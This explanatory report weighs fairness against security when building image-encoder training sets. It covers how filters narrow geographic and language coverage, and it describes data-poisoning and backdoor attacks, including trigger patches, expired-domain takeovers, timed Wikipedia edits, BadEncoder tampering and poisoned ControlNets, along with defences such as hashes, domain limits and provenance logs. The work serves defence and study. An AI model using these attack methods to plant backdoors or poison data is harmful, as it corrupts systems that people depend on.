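Filtering by quality has a similar effect to filtering by language. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. They selected 5 billion English pairs by CLIP score, another 5 billion with their own filter, and 5 billion English pairs at random. Training on the CLIP selection gave a slightly lower ImageNet error rate than training on the random one (23.9% against 24.3%). But both filtered selections gave worse results than the random one on tests of cultural diversity. The CLIP and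 random selections were both in English, so language alone does not explain the CLIP selection's worse results.

The problem could get worse if a model selects its own training data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) presents such a method and warns that it tends to choose examples that confirm what the model has already learned. The method mixes data to counter this, and the paper suggests filtering some groups less strictly than others.

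### How a narrow seed set stays narrow

A developer without captions can select web pictures that resemble a trusted seed set, as the makers of DINOv2 did. If the software retrieves four web pictures for each seed picture, the selected pictures tend to keep the seed set's proportions.

Suppose a seed set has 49,000 pictures of homes in Europe and North America and 1,000 of homes in Africa. Retrieval adds 196,000 pictures like the first group and 4,000 like the second. African homes still make up 2% of the total, even if the web collection contains millions of pictures of them. This assumes that a picture's nearest neighbours come from the same region, which is more likely for a picture of a whole kitchen than for a close-up of a spoon.

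For small seed sets, Oquab and colleagues divided the web pictures into 100,000 clusters and took 10,000 pictures from each cluster that matched more than three seed pictures, up to a million per seed set. Going from three matching seed pictures to four could therefore raise the number of new pictures of a subject from none to 10,000.

Developers still use this approach. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a training set of 161 million pictures. The developers found about 143 million of them by searching 2 billion web pictures for ones similar to those in open datasets. The rest came from existing datasets, mostly ImageNet, whose pictures come largely from Western countries. The developers left out the step that rebalances subjects.

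There are good reasons to expect stricter selection to narrow the data, but the evidence that this harms the model is weak. DINOv2 did well on Dollar Street, but it also had a newer design than SEER, so the effect of data selection can't be separated from the effect of the design. A direct test would be to train the same model on data retrieved with a Western seed set and again on data retrieved with a worldwide one, but no such test appears to have been published.

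### What a list of trusted sites would leave out

A developer could also accept pictures only from websites that are large, have kept the same owner for years and remove harmful content. This would make it harder to plant pictures by buying expired domains or setting up new pages. But it would exclude a village school, a small shop or a local newspaper whose domain name has lapsed once.

Such small sites supply much of the web's variety. Hong and colleagues looked up a random million pairs and found that they came from about 200,000 websites, an average of five pairs per site. Vetting that many sites would be expensive, so a list of approved sites would probably consist of well-known ones.

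Hong and colleagues mention building a dataset from moderated sources, such as reputable news and stock photo sites, as one alternative to filtering. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any category in their study, and British and American news sites did better than those from other countries. But many of these sites sell their pictures, so the money a developer saves on labelling would go to licences instead.

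A selection rule based on the risk of tampering might exclude minority languages first, because many smaller Wikipedia editions are easier to poison than the English one. The developer might not notice the loss. In Wang and colleagues' unfiltered data, Hindi made up 0.27% of pairs, Swahili 0.05% and Maori 0.001%, so removing all three would hardly change the size of the dataset or its results on English tests.

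None of these studies tested a list of trusted sites, so the effect on small sites and languages is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding. Its size would depend on the rule used to select sites.

### The case for selecting

Unfiltered data is biased too, because it favours whatever people post most. Even a very large unfiltered collection contains little Swahili. It can also preserve stereotypes. Wang and colleagues' models matched random ImageNet pictures to "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time. Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not change this, though it did raise a model's accuracy at identifying the country in a Dollar Street picture from 35.9% to 41.7%.

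The datasets people use are geographically very uneven. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied English captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, in Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82).

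More than half of the captions named no place, so the true shares could be different. The datasets had also been filtered, so these figures cannot separate the web's own bias from the filters'. Language clearly affects the shares, though, as South America's was 26.4% in Re-LAION's Spanish captions.

Balancing can correct some of this. Wang and colleagues raised the share of seven rare languages, which together made up 0.8% of the data, to 1% each. Results improved considerably in those languages and fell only slightly in common ones. Chuang and colleagues found that balancing worked better when the limit on common words was set to suit each language. In a test with a small model, this raised ImageNet accuracy to 64.7%, from 61.1% when the English limit was used for every language, and slightly improved results on most of the multilingual tests.

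Sampling evenly from clusters does a similar job for pictures without captions, as it did for DINOv3. *SigLino* (2025) describes a balanced set of 200 million pictures that its developers selected this way from 2.3 billion. But those 2.3 billion came from LAION and another filtered dataset, and balancing cannot restore pictures that an earlier filter removed. A developer who wants broad coverage should therefore balance the data before applying a strict quality filter, or use a looser filter.

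The selection method that helps rare subjects may not be the safest against poisoning. A similarity filter catches many planted pairs but also removes most non-English ones. Balancing favours rare pictures, including any that an attacker planted.

### What a million decisions can reveal

People could check only part of the data. Reviewing 0.1% of a billion pictures means reviewing a million. At one second each, this would take one person about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. At 21 cents per picture, the price assumed earlier for ImageNet, it would cost about $210,000, compared with $210 million for labelling all the pictures.

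Careful review costs more. Basu and colleagues asked three people to say whether each of about 12,000 pictures showed a certain thing, such as a house. Any two of them agreed only 83.6% of the time. Deciding whether a small square belongs in a picture may well be harder. Having three people review each of a million pictures would also require three million decisions.

Now suppose that an attacker has planted 1,000 of the billion pictures. If reviewers check a random fraction $f$ of the data and notice a planted picture with probability $d$ when they see it, the chance of finding at least one is

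$$P(\text{at least one found}) = 1 - (1 - fd)^{1000}$$

With $f$ at 0.1% and reviewers who miss nothing, the chance is 63%. If they miss one planted picture in five, it falls to 55%. A 95% chance would require reviewing about three million pictures, even with perfect reviewers.

Finding one planted picture would also not solve the problem, because a sample of a million would contain only one on average and leave 999 in the rest of the data. A single photograph of a dog with the caption "a china teapot" looks like any other mistake on the web. Reviewers would be more suspicious if they saw the same patch twice, but the chance of two or more planted pictures in the sample is only 26%. If they did recognise one, they could use software to search for others like it.

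Finding no planted images in a review would offer little reassurance. If reviewers checked a million images without making a mistake and found none, the full dataset could still plausibly contain up to about 3,000, and the attack on LAION-400M used 1,000 per target.

Random samples are much better at measuring bias. If 1% of the pictures come from Africa, a sample of 10,000 will usually give a figure between 0.8% and 1.2%. A sample of that size is enough, although the reviewers would need to know where each picture was taken, which many captions don't mention. Developers can therefore check the make-up of a dataset cheaply and have little excuse not to.

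Reviewers looking for planted pictures would do better to check those a detector has flagged, but nobody has yet shown that a detector works on a billion pictures.

### Fairness and security on the same data

No published study appears to have measured both fairness and resistance to poisoning for the same selection of image data. Hong, Pouget, Wang, Chuang and their colleagues did not plant any poisoned images. The researchers who tested poisoning defences reported attack success and overall accuracy, but not how well the cleaned model recognised objects in poor homes.

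The closest work is on tables of personal records instead of pictures. *FR-Train* (2020) used two datasets, one about criminal defendants and the other from a census, to test methods for treating men and women equally. After the researchers poisoned 10% of the training data by changing labels, three existing fairness methods became less accurate and less fair. Cleaning the data first did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. The paper's own method, which handles poisoning and unfairness together during training, lost little accuracy or fairness.

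This shows that fairness and security can affect each other, but not how they do so in image models. Changing a tenth of the labels in a table is very different from hiding 1,000 pictures among a billion.

The evidence on bias is therefore better than the evidence on security. Researchers have measured which pictures a CLIP filter removes and how much English-only data weakens a model's knowledge of other countries. They have also measured how many planted pairs a similarity filter catches, but only in small datasets. It is still an assumption that a list of trusted sites would keep attackers out of a collection of billions of pictures, and that the protection would be worth losing the languages and places the list excludes.

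## What would an informed choice of training images involve?

A team planning an image model should start by considering what the model will be used for and how much harm a planted behaviour could cause in that use. It then has to choose its sources, find out who can change them, and decide what to store, check and record. Early choices limit later ones. For example, a team that never saved its training images can't search them again when a better detector appears.

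### What could a planted behaviour do?

A backdoor only causes harm if someone gets the trigger into the model's input. This is easy on a photo-search website where anyone can upload pictures. A seller could paste the trigger on a picture of a handbag to make the picture appear first in searches, or someone could use the trigger to get a sexual picture past a filter. Getting the trigger into a hospital's X-rays is much harder, because they come from the hospital's own machines. But if patients send in photographs of their skin, outsiders control part of the input.

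The harm also differs, because a photo-search firm can remove a wrong result after a complaint, while a missed tumour can kill a patient. The hospital probably faces fewer attackers, but a single successful attack could do far more damage. It also has to consider patterns that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues found an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions, and a hospital could set off something similar if, for example, its X-rays had a printed label that resembled the trigger.

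The team should also consider how it will use the encoder. A text search compares pictures with sentences, as zero-shot classification does, and simple patch attacks through captions worked much better against zero-shot classification than against a linear probe.

Frequent retraining helps attackers. NIST lists three real poisoning incidents, which involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter, and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware. None involved an image dataset. In all three, attackers supplied bad data to a system that was already in use and still learning. A firm that retrains every month on its users' uploads gives attackers a similar opportunity, because they can see whether an attempt worked and try again.

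### Who can change the sources?

For each source, the team needs to know who can add or replace a picture and how long the change would last. A website's owner can replace pictures for as long as they pay for the domain, while a change on Wikipedia may last only minutes. Only staff can add pictures to a hospital's archive.

If a source has active editors, a delay between an edit and the snapshot gives them time to remove planted material. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing the predictable copying order with a random one, spread over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so the chance of copying an article while a single malicious edit was still up would be about

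$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.10$$

They also suggested copying each article, waiting a day, and then applying any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Of the edits that editors eventually undid, about half were gone within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore leave only a fifth as many of these edits in the copy.

Both methods can fail. An attacker can use several accounts to repeat an edit each time someone undoes it, or choose an article that few people watch. Moderators may also overlook a change that looks harmless to people but affects a model, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem but do not report any change to its procedure.

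Most websites have no outside editors, so waiting helps less there. A team could download each picture twice, several months apart, and keep only those that had not changed. An attacker would then have to control the domain for longer, which the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend as a general aim. But domain names are cheap enough that a few extra months would not deter many attackers.

### Agreement between websites and limits on each one

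A team could also accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Carlini and colleagues suggest this for general web crawls, and the agencies recommend it too, but neither gives a number of sites or tests the idea. The rule would exclude much of the web's variety. It would keep a news agency's photograph of a president that appears on hundreds of websites but exclude an animal shelter's photograph of a dog that appears on only one. The team would also have to count copies before removing duplicates.

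Requiring agreement adds little to an attacker's costs, because the same few domains can each host all the planted pairs. The team can make this harder by limiting how many pictures it accepts from one domain. If an attack needs $n$ planted pairs, each pair has to appear on $k$ sites, and the team accepts at most $c$ pictures per domain, the number of domains the attacker needs is about

$$D = \max\left(k, \frac{nk}{c}\right)$$

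Suppose a domain costs 10 dollars a year and the attack needs 1,000 pairs. Without either rule, one domain is enough. Requiring each pair to appear on five sites raises the attacker's cost to 50 dollars, while a limit of ten pictures per domain raises it to 1,000 dollars. With both rules, the attacker needs 500 domains and pays 5,000 dollars.

Such a limit would also make the team discard many pictures. LAION-400M's 408 million pictures come from about 5.6 million domains, so accepting at most ten from each would leave no more than 56 million. The team would lose fewer pictures if it applied the limit separately to each subject, so that no single site could supply most of the pictures captioned "teapot". On a platform such as Instagram, where everyone shares one domain, the team would have to limit each account instead.

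No published experiment appears to have tested these limits against poisoning. They would do nothing against an attack like Carlini and Terzis's, which needs only three pictures.

### What to store and how to detect changes

The simplest way to prevent later changes to the pictures is to download them once and keep them. At an assumed price of 20 dollars per terabyte a month, storing a 300-terabyte collection on the scale of LAION-5B would cost 6,000 dollars a month. A company that trains large models can afford this, but copyright and privacy rules may prevent it from sharing the copy.

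People who instead share an index can protect its users with hash checks. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same code. The dataset's maintainer publishes each picture's code in the index. The user's download program then computes the code of the downloaded picture and discards the picture if the two codes differ. SHA-256, the method Carlini and colleagues recommended, produces 32-byte codes, so the codes for nearly 6 billion pictures would take up only about 190 gigabytes.

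After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to the download program img2dataset. But three large web datasets released after the study first appeared still had no hashes.

Publishing hashes is useless if nobody checks them. Two older collections of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular unofficial programs for each and found only one that could check the hashes. LAION-5B also had hashes before, but only of the web addresses and captions, so checking them could not detect a replaced picture.

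A hash check only detects changes made after someone computed the hash. If an attacker's picture was already in the dataset, it will pass the check. Carlini and colleagues had no original files for LAION-400M, so its hashes probably come from a later download, which may include pictures that had already changed.

The main drawback of hash checks is that they discard harmless pictures. Conceptual Captions listed 3.3 million pictures in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. The search for takeovers had found almost nothing in this dataset, so most of these pictures had probably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website resizing them or saving them in a different format.

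A perceptual hash would keep more of these pictures, because it gives similar codes to pictures that look similar. COYO-700M comes with such hashes. They can reveal that an advertisement has replaced a photograph, but a determined attacker can get around them by adding a small patch, which may hardly change the code, or by altering a completely different picture until its code matches.

A team can treat the 1.8 million changed pictures as new material and put them through the same filters as a fresh crawl, instead of simply trusting or deleting them. For its own crawls, the team should compute the hashes on the day it downloads the pictures, when this takes almost no extra work.

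### What to check before release

Any team, whatever its image sources, benefits from a trusted subset, which is a set of pictures whose origin and content people have checked. The team can use it to train a filter, repair a model or test the finished product. Checking 20,000 pictures, the number GARD used to repair a model, would cost about 4,200 dollars at 21 cents each. The pictures should come from outside the main crawl, for example from the team's own cameras or an archive, because a sample of the crawl might include planted pictures.

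The team can also look for triggers in the finished model. NIST describes methods that search for a pattern that makes a classifier put almost any picture in the same category. If adding a small square makes the model label dogs, bicycles and X-rays as "teapot", it probably has a backdoor. Other methods train a second model to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones, though this can require thousands of example models.

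Failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that a model is safe. NIST notes that most methods for finding triggers were built for image classifiers and triggers that always look the same. An encoder has no fixed list of categories, so the team would have to test the classifiers or search tools built on it. Researchers have shown that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data. If a shop's logo appears only on pictures of shoes, a model may associate the two whether or not anyone intended it.

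A team that finds a trigger can search its stored training pictures for the same pattern, delete the matches and train again. NIST also describes methods that trace a misclassification back to the training examples responsible, but these need the training data too.

### What to record

Provenance is the record of where a picture came from, when someone collected it and whether it has changed since. A useful entry would include the web addresses of the picture and the page it appeared on, the download date and time, a hash of the file, and the filters the picture passed. If the team later finds a planted picture, it can use these records to find everything else from the same website.

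According to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), the UK's code of practice for AI security asks developers to record how they obtained public training data, for example by listing the address of each scraped page with the date and time. LAION-5B would not meet that example because it lacks the page addresses.

Someone inside the company could alter these records, so the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a digitally signed log that people can add to but not edit. Carlini and colleagues go further and suggest a public log of each dataset's URLs, captions and hashes, so that a maintainer whose systems have been hacked can't give different versions to different users unnoticed.

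The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed records of who made a picture and how they edited it. They acknowledge that the credentials do not show whether the content is true. An attacker can easily sign a patched photograph, so a signature mainly helps if the team already has reason to trust the signer.

### What official guidance requires

Most official guidance on poisoning is advisory. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and foreign partners published an AI data security sheet, mainly for government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages these organisations to review the sheet but does not require them to follow it.

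The sheet recommends that maintainers publish hashes and regularly download their own datasets again to check for changes, and that users discard any picture that fails a hash check. The agencies' most demanding advice is that organisations avoid data crawled from the web if they lack the resources to check it, at least until better systems for establishing trust exist. Few small teams would have the resources to check a billion pictures.

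Some of the agencies' other advice offers less protection than it seems to. They want suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no *known* compromised data, but a supplier that has never looked for planted pictures could truthfully certify this. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. This may help against some attacks, but it made little difference to Carlini and Terzis's backdoor.

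NIST describes its 2025 taxonomy of attacks as voluntary guidance, and the UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* states that the UK's code is also voluntary. NIST suggests countering targeted poisoning by controlling access to the training data, cleaning the data, and keeping records of its origin and integrity, but it warns that such attacks are "notoriously challenging to defend against". It calls protection against tampering by a model's suppliers a critical open problem.

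The EU requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish a summary of their training content. The purpose is transparency, not protection against poisoning. Companies must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

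A company must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used of that type, such as images. If it crawled websites itself, it must name its crawlers, give the months in which they collected data, and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies must also say whether they used customers' data or synthetic data.

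The form does not require hashes or any test for poisoning. The list of domains would help little in an investigation, because it leaves out the smallest ones. A large company that crawled 5.6 million domains, as many as LAION-400M draws on, would list the top 10%, about 560,000, and omit the other five million. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that the rule did not make clear whether companies should choose that 10% by ranking domains separately for each type of content or all together.

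Many image encoders may not need a summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. An encoder that only outputs embeddings does not appear to meet the second condition, although the Commission can make exceptions. The maker of a general-purpose model usually also has to tell companies that build on it where the training data came from and how the maker selected it, but makers of some open-source models do not.

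### Licensed and synthetic pictures

A licence from a photo library gives the team a known supplier, a contract and usually better records. But if the library accepts uploads from freelance photographers, an attacker could still submit poisoned pictures. So the team should ask how the library checks its contributors and whether it can trace and withdraw their pictures.

Price limits how many pictures a team can license. If each licence cost 21 cents, the price assumed earlier for a label, a billion pictures would cost 210 million dollars. At such prices, licensed pictures suit a trusted subset or a narrow product better than a general encoder.

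Synthetic pictures come from an image generator, so an outsider can't post them to the web in advance. But an attacker may have poisoned the data used to train the generator. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, tested such an attack on ControlNets, add-ons that let users guide a generator with, for example, the outlines of an existing picture. They trained each add-on on 1,000 pictures. In 1% of the examples, they put a small logo in the outlines and replaced the correct result with a sexual or otherwise unsuitable picture. When the logo later appeared in an outline, the generator produced that kind of picture 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the generator and dataset.

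Such a backdoor would usually do nothing if a team drew its own outlines, because they would not contain the logo. If the team made outlines from web pictures instead, an attacker could post pictures with the logo. Lapid and Dubin did not test whether an encoder trained on the resulting pictures would also learn a backdoor.

Nightshade shows a more direct way a generator could spoil training data. A generator that has learned to draw cats when prompted for dogs could produce thousands of pictures of cats with captions about dogs. A similarity filter would probably reject many of them, but no filter can make up for what the generator never learned. If it was trained on few pictures of homes in rural Africa, its own pictures of them are likely to be inaccurate, and producing more will not help.

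### Ready-made encoders

A company that downloads a pretrained encoder avoids most of the cost of collecting data and training. But it also accepts the developer's choice of training images, including any poisoned images and any gaps in coverage.

Someone may have tampered with the encoder as well. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) trained a clean encoder further so that pictures with a trigger got embeddings close to those of a chosen object, while the embeddings of ordinary pictures stayed almost the same. In one test, a traffic-sign classifier built on the altered encoder put 99% of pictures with the trigger in the attacker's chosen category. In most tests, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most one percentage point.

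The attack also worked when Jia and colleagues altered encoders released by Google and OpenAI. Two methods for detecting backdoors failed to identify the affected classifiers. The researchers consider two possible attackers, the encoder's maker and someone who republishes an altered copy.

A company can protect itself against altered copies by downloading the encoder from its original maker and comparing the file's hash with the one the maker published. Under the UK's code, developers should publish such hashes. But the hash will still match if the maker tampered with the encoder or trained it on poisoned pictures, so the company has to decide how far it trusts the maker, and may want to repair or test the model before using it.

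### A hospital and a photo-search firm

Suppose a hospital with two engineers and 40,000 labelled X-rays wants software that moves urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue. A photo-search firm with a large engineering team wants people in thirty countries to be able to find pictures by typing a description, and it accepts uploads from anyone. Both are considering four options.

In this example, the old index has no hashes, and the hashed snapshot is a stored copy of web images with a hash for each file.

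| Option | Who could have poisoned it | Coverage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old index | Anyone who posted before collection, and later owners of the domains | Broad but outdated, with missing pictures | Downloading, storage, training |
| Fresh crawl | Anyone who posts before the crawl, with any caption | Broadest and most recent | Crawling, filtering, legal review, storage, training |
| Hashed snapshot | Anyone who posted before the snapshot | Fixed at its date | Storage, training |
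| Published encoder | Anyone who poisoned the maker's data, the maker, or whoever altered the copy | Depends on the maker's choices | Labelled pictures, testing |

The old index is a poor choice for both. It has the same risk from early posts as a snapshot of the same age, and new owners of the domains it links to can still replace pictures. If its maintainer publishes hashes, checking the downloaded pictures against them removes most of this extra risk, but after five years only a third of the pictures may be left.

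The hospital gains little from a fresh crawl. It doesn't need recent products or captions in thirty languages, and two engineers could not check a billion web pictures. The agencies' advice is another reason to avoid a crawl. A published encoder is a more realistic choice. The hospital could get it from the original maker, check its hash, ask how the maker selected and checked the training pictures, and fit a linear probe on its own X-rays. It should then test whether adding printed labels, small squares and other marks to X-rays changes the results. Doctors should still read every scan, so that an error by the model delays a diagnosis instead of preventing one.

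This choice depends on whether an encoder trained on ordinary photographs works well on X-rays, which the hospital would have to test. If it doesn't, or if the maker will not answer questions about its data, several hospitals could train an encoder on their combined archives. Self-supervised learning would still save them the cost of labelling, and outsiders could not add pictures through the web. The encoder might work less well for patients or machines that are rare in the archives, and the hospitals would need permission to use the scans.

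The photo-search firm has good reasons to choose a fresh crawl. Its customers search for new products and local places in many languages, and a wrong result is usually easy to correct. The crawl exposes the firm to more attackers because they can supply both the pictures and the captions. The firm can reduce this risk by rejecting pictures whose captions don't match, limiting how many pictures of each subject come from one domain, and keeping a trusted subset in all its main languages. If it stores and hashes the pictures as it downloads them, it can use that snapshot for later searches and retraining.

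The firm should not rely on the same encoder both for search and for blocking sexual or illegal pictures. Planted pictures in the LAION-400M experiment made a safety filter block harmless pictures, and an attacker could also try to make a filter let harmful ones through. A separate filter trained on checked pictures would make one attack less likely to affect both search and safety.

Small changes to the example could reverse these choices. If the firm had only two engineers, it would probably do better with a published multilingual encoder than with a crawl it couldn't check. If the hospital started accepting skin photographs from patients' phones, an outsider could easily submit one containing a trigger, and the hospital would have a stronger reason to pay for an encoder trained on pictures from known sources.
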